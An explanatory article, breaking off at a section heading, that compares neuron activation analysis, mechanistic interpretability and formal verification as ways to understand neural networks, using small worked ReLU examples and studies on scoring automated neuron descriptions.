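# Neuron activation analysis, mechanistic interpretability and formal specifications as routes to transparency in neural networks

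## What the three methods examine and what each can claim

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. The finished network may translate text or recognise traffic signs very well, but its developer has only a long list of numbers and can seldom tell from them how the network gets from an input to an output.

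Researchers try to make that process transparent with three families of methods. Neuron activation analysis records what individual units of the network respond to. Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer the computation behind a behaviour, chiefly by altering parts of the network and measuring the effect. Formal specification states a property of the network mathematically, and verification attempts to prove that it holds for every input in a stated set. These methods support different kinds of claim, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one kind to support another.

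### The parts of a network

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a weight matrix **A**, a bias vector **b** and an activation function *f*. Given the input **x**, the layer outputs *f*(**Ax** + **b**). Each row of the matrix holds the weights of one unit. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, sums the results, adds its own bias and applies the activation function. This function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit in a hidden layer, between the input and the output, is called a *neuron*. Its output is its *activation*, which varies with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

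Even a tiny network can be opaque. Bollig compares two networks, each with two inputs and three hidden ReLU units. The first has the weights 1, −1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so one may guess that it approximates the same function. But it is not evident from the weights that it does, or how large its error can be.

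Large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Every position in the sequence has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. The network is a series of blocks, and each block adds to this vector twice:

- **Attention** moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" vector from the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector from every position it may draw on. The match between the query and each key sets a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.
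- **The MLP block** (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It is a small network of the ordinary kind, and the units of its intermediate layer are the transformer's neurons.

Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block takes the stream from x to x′ = x + attention(x), and then to x′ + MLP(x′). Because the contributions add up, any component can influence every later one, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out. An experimenter can also subtract one component's contribution and add another in its place.

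Three more terms concern what activations represent. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion among many activations. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This would explain polysemantic neurons, though researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found "feature" hard to define. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

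The individual coordinates of the residual stream do not count as neurons because none of them is special. One could rotate the stream's coordinates and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave exactly as before. In an MLP block, the activation function acts on each number separately, which breaks this symmetry and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units.

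### An example network

A network small enough to check by hand will serve throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

For the input (0.9, 0.2), the difference x1 − x2 is 0.7, so h1 = 0.7. x2 − x1 is −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0, so h2 = 0. The output is y = 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. Swapping the inputs gives h1 = 0, h2 = 0.7 and the same output. The network computes the absolute difference |x1 − x2|.

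These weights are hand-picked, but training can produce the same arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six neurons to output the absolute values of three numbers. For each number x, the trained network had a "positive side" neuron, ReLU(x), and a "negative side" neuron, ReLU(−x), and the output layer added their activations.

### Three kinds of claim

**"h1 responds when x1 exceeds x2"** describes a correlation observed in a sample of inputs. Other descriptions may fit the same sample. If x2 were 0.1 in every sampled pair, "h1 responds when x1 exceeds 0.1" would fit equally well. A correlation also doesn't show that a neuron affects the output. If the network had a third neuron that was an exact copy of h1 but had an outgoing weight of 0, the description would predict its activation perfectly even though it had no effect on the output.

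**"The output is the absolute difference because these two units split the cases"** is a causal explanation, so testing it requires an intervention. One such intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with a fixed value. On the input (0.9, 0.2), setting h1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0, while setting h2 to 0 changes nothing. On (0.2, 0.9), setting h2 to 0 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0, while setting h1 to 0 changes nothing. These four runs support the claim that the units split the cases, and the weights show how each unit computes its part.

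The statement **"y is at most 1 for every allowed input"** covers infinitely many inputs, but a short argument proves it. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so at most one neuron is above 0, and neither can exceed 1 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Sampling cannot replace such an argument. For example, the statement "y is always less than 1" is false because y is exactly 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a million random samples would almost certainly miss both points and seem to confirm it.

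*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines the verification problem in the usual way, with a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs. The task is to find an input that meets the condition and produces an unsafe output, or to prove that none exists. For the example network, x1 and x2 must lie between 0 and 1, and an output is unsafe if y > 1. Verifiers, the programs that perform this task, generally rely on computed bounds on the activations.

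*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, a standard way to distinguish correlation from cause, to language models. The hierarchy has three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual), and evidence at one level is not enough to justify a claim at a higher one. The paper's running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. They may still not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not survive a new jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round refusals).

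A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a particular answer would have been a refusal had the activations been different. In the example network, one extra run settles such a question, because the intervention changes one number and leaves the inputs and weights alone. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable, since a researcher must first specify what stays fixed when a part changes. The universal claim about y is not on this ladder, because it covers inputs and outputs and mentions no internal cause.

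Such mismatches appear to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This figure measures wording more than error, because they assigned each claim to a rung by its verb ("encodes", "mediates"), and some authors use such verbs loosely by convention. Readers can judge a claim better by the experiment behind it than by its verb.

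### Choosing a method

| Method | Question asked | Access needed | Form of the answer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation analysis | What does this neuron respond to? | Activations on many inputs | A description, with a measure of how well it predicts activations on new inputs | Inputs that fit the description and leave the neuron inactive, or inputs outside it that activate the neuron |
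| Mechanistic interpretability | Which parts produce this behaviour, and how? | Activations, the means to change them during a run, and usually the weights | A circuit: a set of parts and connections, the role of each, and the measured effects of interventions | An intervention whose effect differs from the one the account predicts |
| Formal verification | Does the property hold for every input in the stated set? | All the weights and the architecture | A proof, a counterexample, or no verdict within the time allowed | One allowed input whose output violates the property |

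A counterexample to a proved property would point to a fault in the proof or the verifier, or to a difference between the mathematical model of the network and the network in use.

Auditors sort access to a model into levels. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, which includes some hidden activations in the classification of *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it allows stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation of the model. A single bad output can refute a universal claim about a model, but outputs alone can prove such a claim only if there are few enough possible inputs to try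 them all. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the internals of leading models is still highly limited and depends on the developer's discretion. Outsiders can therefore seldom check claims about a model's neurons or circuits for themselves unless the developer has published the weights.

### Why a proof and a mechanism can come apart

The proof that y is at most 1 constrains the output and leaves the inside open. A network that outputs 0.5 whatever the input has the same property. Nor does a much stronger specification settle the matter. Consider a network with three neurons:

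y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

On (0.9, 0.2) this network gives 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.7, and it gives |x1 − x2| for every allowed input. But it has no neuron that responds when x2 exceeds x1, so the explanation that two units split the cases is false for this network. A proof that the output is always |x1 − x2| holds for both networks, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Their simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models, and requires no understanding of how the models work.

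Conversely, an account can be right about nearly all inputs but wrong in a small region. Suppose the original example network had one more neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), with an outgoing weight of 200. The neuron would be active on only one in 20,000 of the allowed inputs, measured by area, so a thousand random tests would most likely never activate it. Every ablation on those inputs would then support the two-unit account. But on (1, 1) the output would be 2, so the claim that y never exceeds 1 would be false.

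Explanations of trained networks can fail to cover small sets of inputs. Gross and colleagues also worked out the mechanism of their models, in which the attention head attends mostly to the largest integers and copies whatever it attends to. The copying is reliable only for integers above roughly 6, so the explanation does not cover sequences made up entirely of smaller integers, which are about 0.01% of all sequences.

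uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso went looking for bad cases in three published circuits. One is meant to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one person gives an object to another. They replaced the contributions from outside the circuit with contributions from a different input, and measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the full model's. Over a million pairs of inputs the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Their test was harsher than the original one, because they paired inputs more freely, and a circuit for comparing years held up much better under it.

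Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to measure the gap. Working on small image classifiers, they removed components one at a time as long as the remaining circuit's output stayed close to the full network's. When they checked closeness only on sampled inputs, the finished circuit stayed close throughout the surrounding region of inputs in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When a verifier had to certify each removal for the whole region, the figure was necessarily 100%, because the procedure kept only certified removals. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but on one set of small photographs each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. The certificate guarantees that the circuit and the network agree within a tolerance over that region, but researchers must still work out what the circuit computes.

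## Describing what a neuron responds to and testing the description

Researchers often begin working out what a network computes by studying single neurons. They run the network on a large collection of text or images, find the inputs that most activate one neuron, and write down what those inputs have in common. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, count this among the early lines of work in interpretability. The method needs no extra training and very little mathematics.

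Describing a neuron from a short list of examples can easily give wrong answers, since people and language models can find something in common in almost any such list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It examines the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers describe in much the same way as neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild activations using only a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Of a random sample of these units, 79% received a rule, but only 26% passed a test on held-out examples.

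### From activations to a description

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a neuron and one pole, and check that the neuron fires at all, meaning that its activation passes a threshold the researcher has set. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that in some layers of OPT-66b, a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text.
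2. Run a corpus through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token. The corpus should resemble the text that the eventual claim is about. Set part of it aside for the last step.
3. Sample passages from the whole range of activations: the very strongest, some from each lower band, and some on which the neuron is silent.
4. Look for what the active passages share and the silent ones lack. This includes the text around the active token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Anyone who looked only at the tokens on which it fires would see a jumble of unrelated words. Other neurons in these models respond to the absolute position of a token in the text, whatever the token is.
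5. Write a description precise enough to be wrong. "The token after a comma" makes predictions that "punctuation" does not.
6. Test the description on the passages set aside in step 2.

The choice of pole matters because in many current language models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. One of them, the gate, passes through an activation function that turns most negative numbers into something close to 0, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other sum. When that result is well above 0, the activation takes the sign of the other sum, which can be positive or negative. Quite different texts can produce strong activations at the two poles, so each pole needs its own description.

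How much of a neuron's activation range a description should cover is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on neurons in image and language models, mentions a neuron whose strongest activations concern the *Titanic*. Its weaker activations also include voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The *Titanic*" and "voyages and machines of the steamship era" are both defensible labels, for different ranges. One reason to give the strong activations priority is that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, exert most of their influence on later computation above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. A description of strong activations should still state its range, or readers will assume it covers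 the whole range.

An automated tool wrongly described the *Titanic* neuron as having several "unrelated jobs". Closer inspection showed that it often responded where the next word was "boat". The tool's description missed this because it was based only on the preceding text.

Finding a neuron's rare uses requires a large sample of its firings. Tigges and colleagues report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A mode is a group of firings in which the neuron plays the same computational role. If a second mode makes up 1% of a neuron's firings, ten firings drawn at random will miss it about nine times out of ten, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the second mode is always a little weaker than the first, the ten strongest firings may never include it, however many passages the researcher runs, and "Colorado" would then look like a complete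 description.

### Feature visualization

With an image model, researchers can also construct an input that strongly activates the neuron instead of searching for one. Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and computes how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the neuron's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. Without added constraints, the result is usually fine-grained static that people can't interpret, so practitioners penalise such patterns or shift the image slightly between steps.

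Constructing an image that activates a neuron can separate what causes the neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs on grass, a constructed image full of fur with nothing green in it suggests that the neuron responds to the dogs.

But the input that excites a neuron most may not resemble the inputs that normally excite it. Suppose we add the term 200·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), which is 0 on nearly all inputs, to the first neuron of the previous section's example network, ReLU(x1 − x2). The new unit reaches its highest value, 2, at (1, 1), while the original rule reaches at most 1, at (1, 0). A search for the strongest input would therefore return (1, 1), where the original rule gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues built image networks with this kind of flaw in 2023, and the visualizations showed patterns unrelated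 to how the units responded to natural images. A sensible precaution is to find ordinary photographs that contain the visualized pattern and check that the neuron fires on them.

### What the neuron adds to the output

A neuron in a transformer can be described by its output as well as by the inputs it responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. One can ask which tokens this vector makes the model more likely to produce.

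The oldest tool for this is the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix W, the unembedding matrix, turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies W earlier, skipping the remaining layers. For a neuron with output vector **w**, the researcher computes W**w**, sorts the scores and reads off the top tokens. When its activation is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of **w**, so it promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

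This assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing at every layer, and in early layers the logit lens often gives unreadable results. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of coordinates. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in 2026 in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it holds the answer to the question of how much each coordinate of the final residual stream would change if one changed each coordinate at an earlier layer by a tiny amount. The answer differs from text to text, so the method averages:

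J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text gives one matrix per layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the readout for a neuron is WJ**w** instead of W**w**.

A stream with two coordinates shows the difference. Suppose the unembedding matrix maps the first coordinate to "cat" and the second to "dog". The logit lens then gives the label "cat" to an early neuron whose output vector is (1, 0). But suppose the later layers, averaged over many texts, turn each unit in the first coordinate into 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Then J times (1, 0) is (0.1, 0.9), and the J-lens ranks "dog" first.

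Averaging over texts also separates what a vector tends to make the model produce from what it happened to contribute in one sentence. The lens handles only concepts that fit in a single token (extensions exist for longer ones), and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute derivatives so erratic that they corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad ones. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges the many variants in a family tree and defines a lens loosely, as something that turns activations into output that is somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". The "maybe" is fair because the J-lens predicts the effect of a small change averaged over contexts. Finding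 out what a neuron did in a particular text requires intervening in that text.

Looking at what a neuron adds to the output can show what its inputs have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. From these inputs alone, the neuron would look polysemantic. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. The token comes from the neuron's negative pole, the only one at which its gate is open.

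*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case for describing units by their effect on the output, partly because finding the inputs that activate a unit takes a lot of computation. But input and output descriptions predict different things, so a single label that mixes them can't be tested cleanly. "Fires on password tools and Gospels" predicts when the neuron will be active, and "adds John" predicts what follows when it is.

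### Automated descriptions

Nobody can read examples by hand for every neuron of a large model. Earlier automated methods compared each unit with a list of concepts fixed in advance. Since 2023, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) recounts, researchers have increasingly let a language model word the description freely. (Natural language autoencoders, which put a whole activation vector into words, are a different method.)

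In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method that later work followed, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages with the neuron's activation at each token, and it wrote an explanation. A language model acting as a simulator then used only the explanation and some text to predict the activation at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cammarata, who started the project, writes that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

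That figure is hard to interpret, because a low score can come from a neuron without a clear role, a weak explainer, a poor simulator or an unsuitable sample. Cammarata now attributes much of the low scoring to the tools and the older models, and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main role.

In 2024 researchers trained a model specifically to describe neurons and ran it on all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On neurons that people had annotated, its descriptions scored slightly better than the human ones on an automated measure of quality, 0.61 against 0.55. A model like this writes each description in a single pass from the passages it is given, so it cannot get more if they are misleading.

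Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an agent for image models that can find the images that most activate a unit, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit an existing image and keep a log of its experiments. Editing improves on collecting examples because the agent can, for instance, remove the grass from a picture of a dog and see whether the activation drops. MAIA's developers compared it with an earlier single-step method and with people who had the same tools and instructions.

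For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) revises its descriptions in rounds, using the neuron's real activations as feedback. On three open models, its descriptions correlated better with those activations than descriptions from single-pass methods did. However, it describes a neuron from the texts that activate it highly, so its results apply mainly to high activations. The agent in *Automating Interpretability with Agents* works on features from sparse autoencoders and follows the steps a careful human would. It gathers top examples, examples from across the activation range and the tokens the feature promotes. It then writes passages that should and should not activate the feature, changes the feature's activation to see the effect on the output, scores the explanation and refines it. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, describing all 458,752 neurons of the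 small Llama model would cost about $179,000 to $780,000. A laboratory could afford that, but most auditors could not and would have to choose which neurons to describe.

### Three tests and a worked example

Testers use three main methods, and each can go wrong in its own way.

In a detection test, a judge reads the description and some fresh passages, and decides for each passage whether the neuron fires on it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a typical test on a transformer designed to keep only a few neurons active at a time. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to classify 20 held-out passages, 10 active and 10 silent. It was right 86.6% of the time. This is a 43% relative improvement on an ordinary transformer with the same loss, which implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary one.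 Guessing would score 50%, so the sparse model beat chance by about 37 percentage points and the ordinary one by about 11.

In a simulation test, such as the one Bills and colleagues used, the judge predicts the neuron's activation at each token from the description. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron from the network, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the activations that a judge had simulated from the description. In the range of strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Unlike plain correlation, this version of the test weights errors by how much they harm the model's predictions.

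The third test is to write new text from the description and see whether the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had agents produce descriptions by experiment, and a model used these to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Strong firing is good evidence that a description includes something that drives the neuron, but no evidence that the description is complete, because a writer who knows only one trigger will keep using it.

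Suppose a neuron fires on 50 of 1,000 passages. A narrow description fits 40 passages, and the neuron fires on 30 of them. The neuron therefore fires on 75% of the passages that fit the description (30 of 40), and the description covers 60% of the neuron's firings (30 of 50). A broad description that fits 145 passages, including all 50 on which the neuron fires, covers 100% of the firings, but the neuron fires on only about 34% of the passages that fit it (50 of 145).

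| | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that fit | 40 | 145 |
| Passages that fit and fire | 30 | 50 |
| Share of fitting passages that fire | 75% | 34% |
| Share of firings described | 60% | 100% |
| Expected accuracy with equal numbers of active and silent passages | 79% | 95% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Correlation | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that both fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For the narrow description, this is 30/60, or 0.5.

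The broad description scores much higher than the narrow one on the balanced detection test, although the neuron is silent on two thirds of the passages that fit the broad description. This is because 855 of the 950 silent passages don't fit it, so a judge using it gets 90% of the silent examples right. The narrow description scores higher on IoU and correlation. Plain accuracy over all 1,000 passages is an even worse measure than balanced detection, because a description that fits nothing would be right on the 950 silent passages and score 95%.

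A rater who checks only the ten strongest activations learns even less. All ten may well be among the 30 passages that fit the narrow description and make the neuron fire. The narrow description would then score ten out of ten, even though it misses 20 firings and wrongly predicts 10 others. The broad description would also score ten out of ten, as would a description that just said "text".

### Which scores detect a bad description

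Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this weakness. For each neuron, they took the best or correct concept and a list of the inputs labelled as containing that concept. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of the labels at random to imitate a description that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones to imitate a description that is too general. Both changes make the description worse, so a sound score should fall. They set a lenient threshold, requiring a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for over 90% of neurons.

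The neurons came from eight settings in vision and language models. The table gives the percentage of these real neurons for which each score fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings described | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that fire | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
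| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Five scores passed, both here and on simulated ideal neurons: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines the shares in the first two rows) and AUPRC (which summarises the trade-off between those shares over all thresholds). Most failures occurred because neurons tend to fire rarely, and a score dominated by inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire hardly changes when the description does. On simulated neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score except the first in the table could detect extra labels.

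Several popular tests are poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad. Some studies show crowdworkers the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only the share of firings that the description covers, and only for the strongest firings. On real neurons, this score never fell when the labels were doubled. A test with ten active and ten silent passages measures balanced accuracy, so the 86.6% for the sparse transformer is weak evidence about whether its descriptions are too broad. The 95% that Tigges and colleagues report for predicting whether a neuron fires in a passage is open to the same doubt, because the comparison was with random text, which is rarely close to the description. A harder test would draw its silent examples from passages that fit the description or nearly do.

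The last row of the table concerns the original method of Bills and colleagues, who took part of their sample from the strongest activations and the rest at random. This mixture turns a good scoring method into a poor one, because the test becomes close to one that uses only the top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why an earlier audit found low F1-scores for explanations that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly. Generated inputs have the opposite bias and favour descriptions that are too specific. If a tester writes texts about dogs to check the label "dogs", the test treats all other texts as containing no dogs, even when some do, and the label passes even if the neuron fires on all pets.

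Passing these tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is good. So Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked the correct description above the wrong ones. Perfect ranking would give 1 and guessing about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.87 for cosine similarity and only 0.66 for correlation on the mixed sample. Correlation over a uniform sample looks like the best default for most purposes. Reporting the two shares beside it lets readers see in which direction a description fails.

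Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of a neuron's firings that the description covers, and "precision" for the share of inputs fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Other authors swap the two terms, so a reader has to check the formula.

### How many inputs a score needs

Even a good score is an estimate from a sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far that estimate can be from the true value. They treat the search for a description as machine learning in reverse, looking for a concept that matches a unit of the network rather than a network that matches a human concept. This lets them apply the standard bounds on the error of a learned model.

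The bound for accuracy is the square root of ln(2/δ)/(2n), where n is the number of inputs and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 passages, the bound is about 4 percentage points. The other scores use the same formula, but only some of the inputs count towards n. In the worked example, 40 passages fit the description, so the share of them that fire, 75%, is uncertain by 21 points either way. The share of firing passages that fit, 60%, is based on 50 passages and is uncertain by 19 points. The IoU of 0.50 is based on the 60 passages that fit or fire and could be off by 0.18. A thousand passages are therefore too few to estimate these three scores precisely for a neuron that fires on one passage in twenty.

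Choosing the best of many candidate descriptions requires a larger sample, because some candidate will fit the sample by luck. Yan and colleagues account for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, reducing the error of an IoU to 0.05 takes about 2,100 passages that either fit the description or make the neuron fire. At the rate in the example, finding that many means running about 35,000 passages. The true IoU of the chosen candidate is then at most 0.10, twice the error, below that of the best candidate on the list. The chosen candidate may still be a bad description if the list contains no good one.

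The guarantee applies to the score regardless of what it measures. In simulations with 1,000 random datasets per setting, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy converged fastest. In one setting, the neuron fired on 5% of inputs and the concept was present in 0.1% of them. Accuracy was 95% and could be estimated closely from a modest sample, yet the concept accounted for less than 2% of the neuron's firings. Accuracy also fails both sanity checks, so it is one of the worst scores to rely on even though it is the easiest to estimate.

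Yan and colleagues also address stability, meaning whether a different sample would have led to a different description. Their method draws many new datasets from the original one, repeats the search on each, and returns a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of containing the true one. If the set contains both "dog" and "grass", a researcher knows that the sample is not enough to determine which concept is correct.

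These guarantees all assume that the test inputs are a random sample from the population the claim is about. Changing the corpus breaks that assumption, and descriptions do change with the corpus. Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the corpus among the reasons many researchers gave up on neurons, and trace it to work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2021 on an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT.

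The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how a description can fit a corpus perfectly and still be wrong on other inputs. In a corpus where x2 is always 0.1, the description from the previous section, "fires when x1 exceeds 0.1", is always correct. In one where x1 is always 0.9, so is "fires when x2 is below 0.9". Both descriptions predict that the neuron fires on the input (0.5, 0.8), but its activation there is 0. More samples from either corpus would never reveal the mistake, but a tester who varies both inputs will find it almost immediately.

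## Whether single neurons are the right unit to study

This work on descriptions assumes that neurons are worth describing. By 2023 most interpretability researchers doubted that and had turned to directions in activation space or to the learned dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Since late 2025 several groups have gone back to neurons with better tools, and they report that neurons are much easier to understand than the field believed. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because researchers are answering different questions.

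### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher tracing a circuit from such a neuron to a later layer can't tell whether it is passing on a cat or a car. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found an apparent reason. In the same network, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across neurons that also detected other things, and that later layers would recover it. Researchers used this circuit as their example when they first presented superposition.

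Elhage and colleagues then used toy models to show that a network can gain from storing features this way. In a simple case, a network has a single number, h, in which to store two independent features, x1 and x2, and it has to rebuild both from h. Each feature is present with probability p. When present, its value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and otherwise it is 0. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. The network can use either of two strategies.

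- **Keep one feature.** Set h = x1. The network rebuilds x1 exactly, and its best guess for x2 is always the average, p/2. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4.
- **Share the number.** Set h = x1 − x2, and rebuild the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), the two neurons of the example network. If only one feature is present, both come back exactly right. If both are present they interfere, and each comes back too small: 0.9 and 0.2 come back as 0.7 and 0. The expected loss is p²/3.

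Sharing between the two features gives a lower loss than keeping only one when p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7. Interference adds to the loss only when both features are active at once, which seldom happens if each is rare. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with one feature kept. At p = 0.9, it is 0.27 with sharing and 0.10 with one feature kept.

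Trained toy networks behaved the same way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour, and the network has to filter this out with a negative bias and a ReLU.

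Superposition seemed likely in language models because text has a huge number of features, most of them rare. Toy models show that superposition can help a network, but not that trained language models use it. Scores from 2023 fitted the idea well, however. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's automated descriptions explained 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons well, or 1.7%.

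### The image-model evidence, reread

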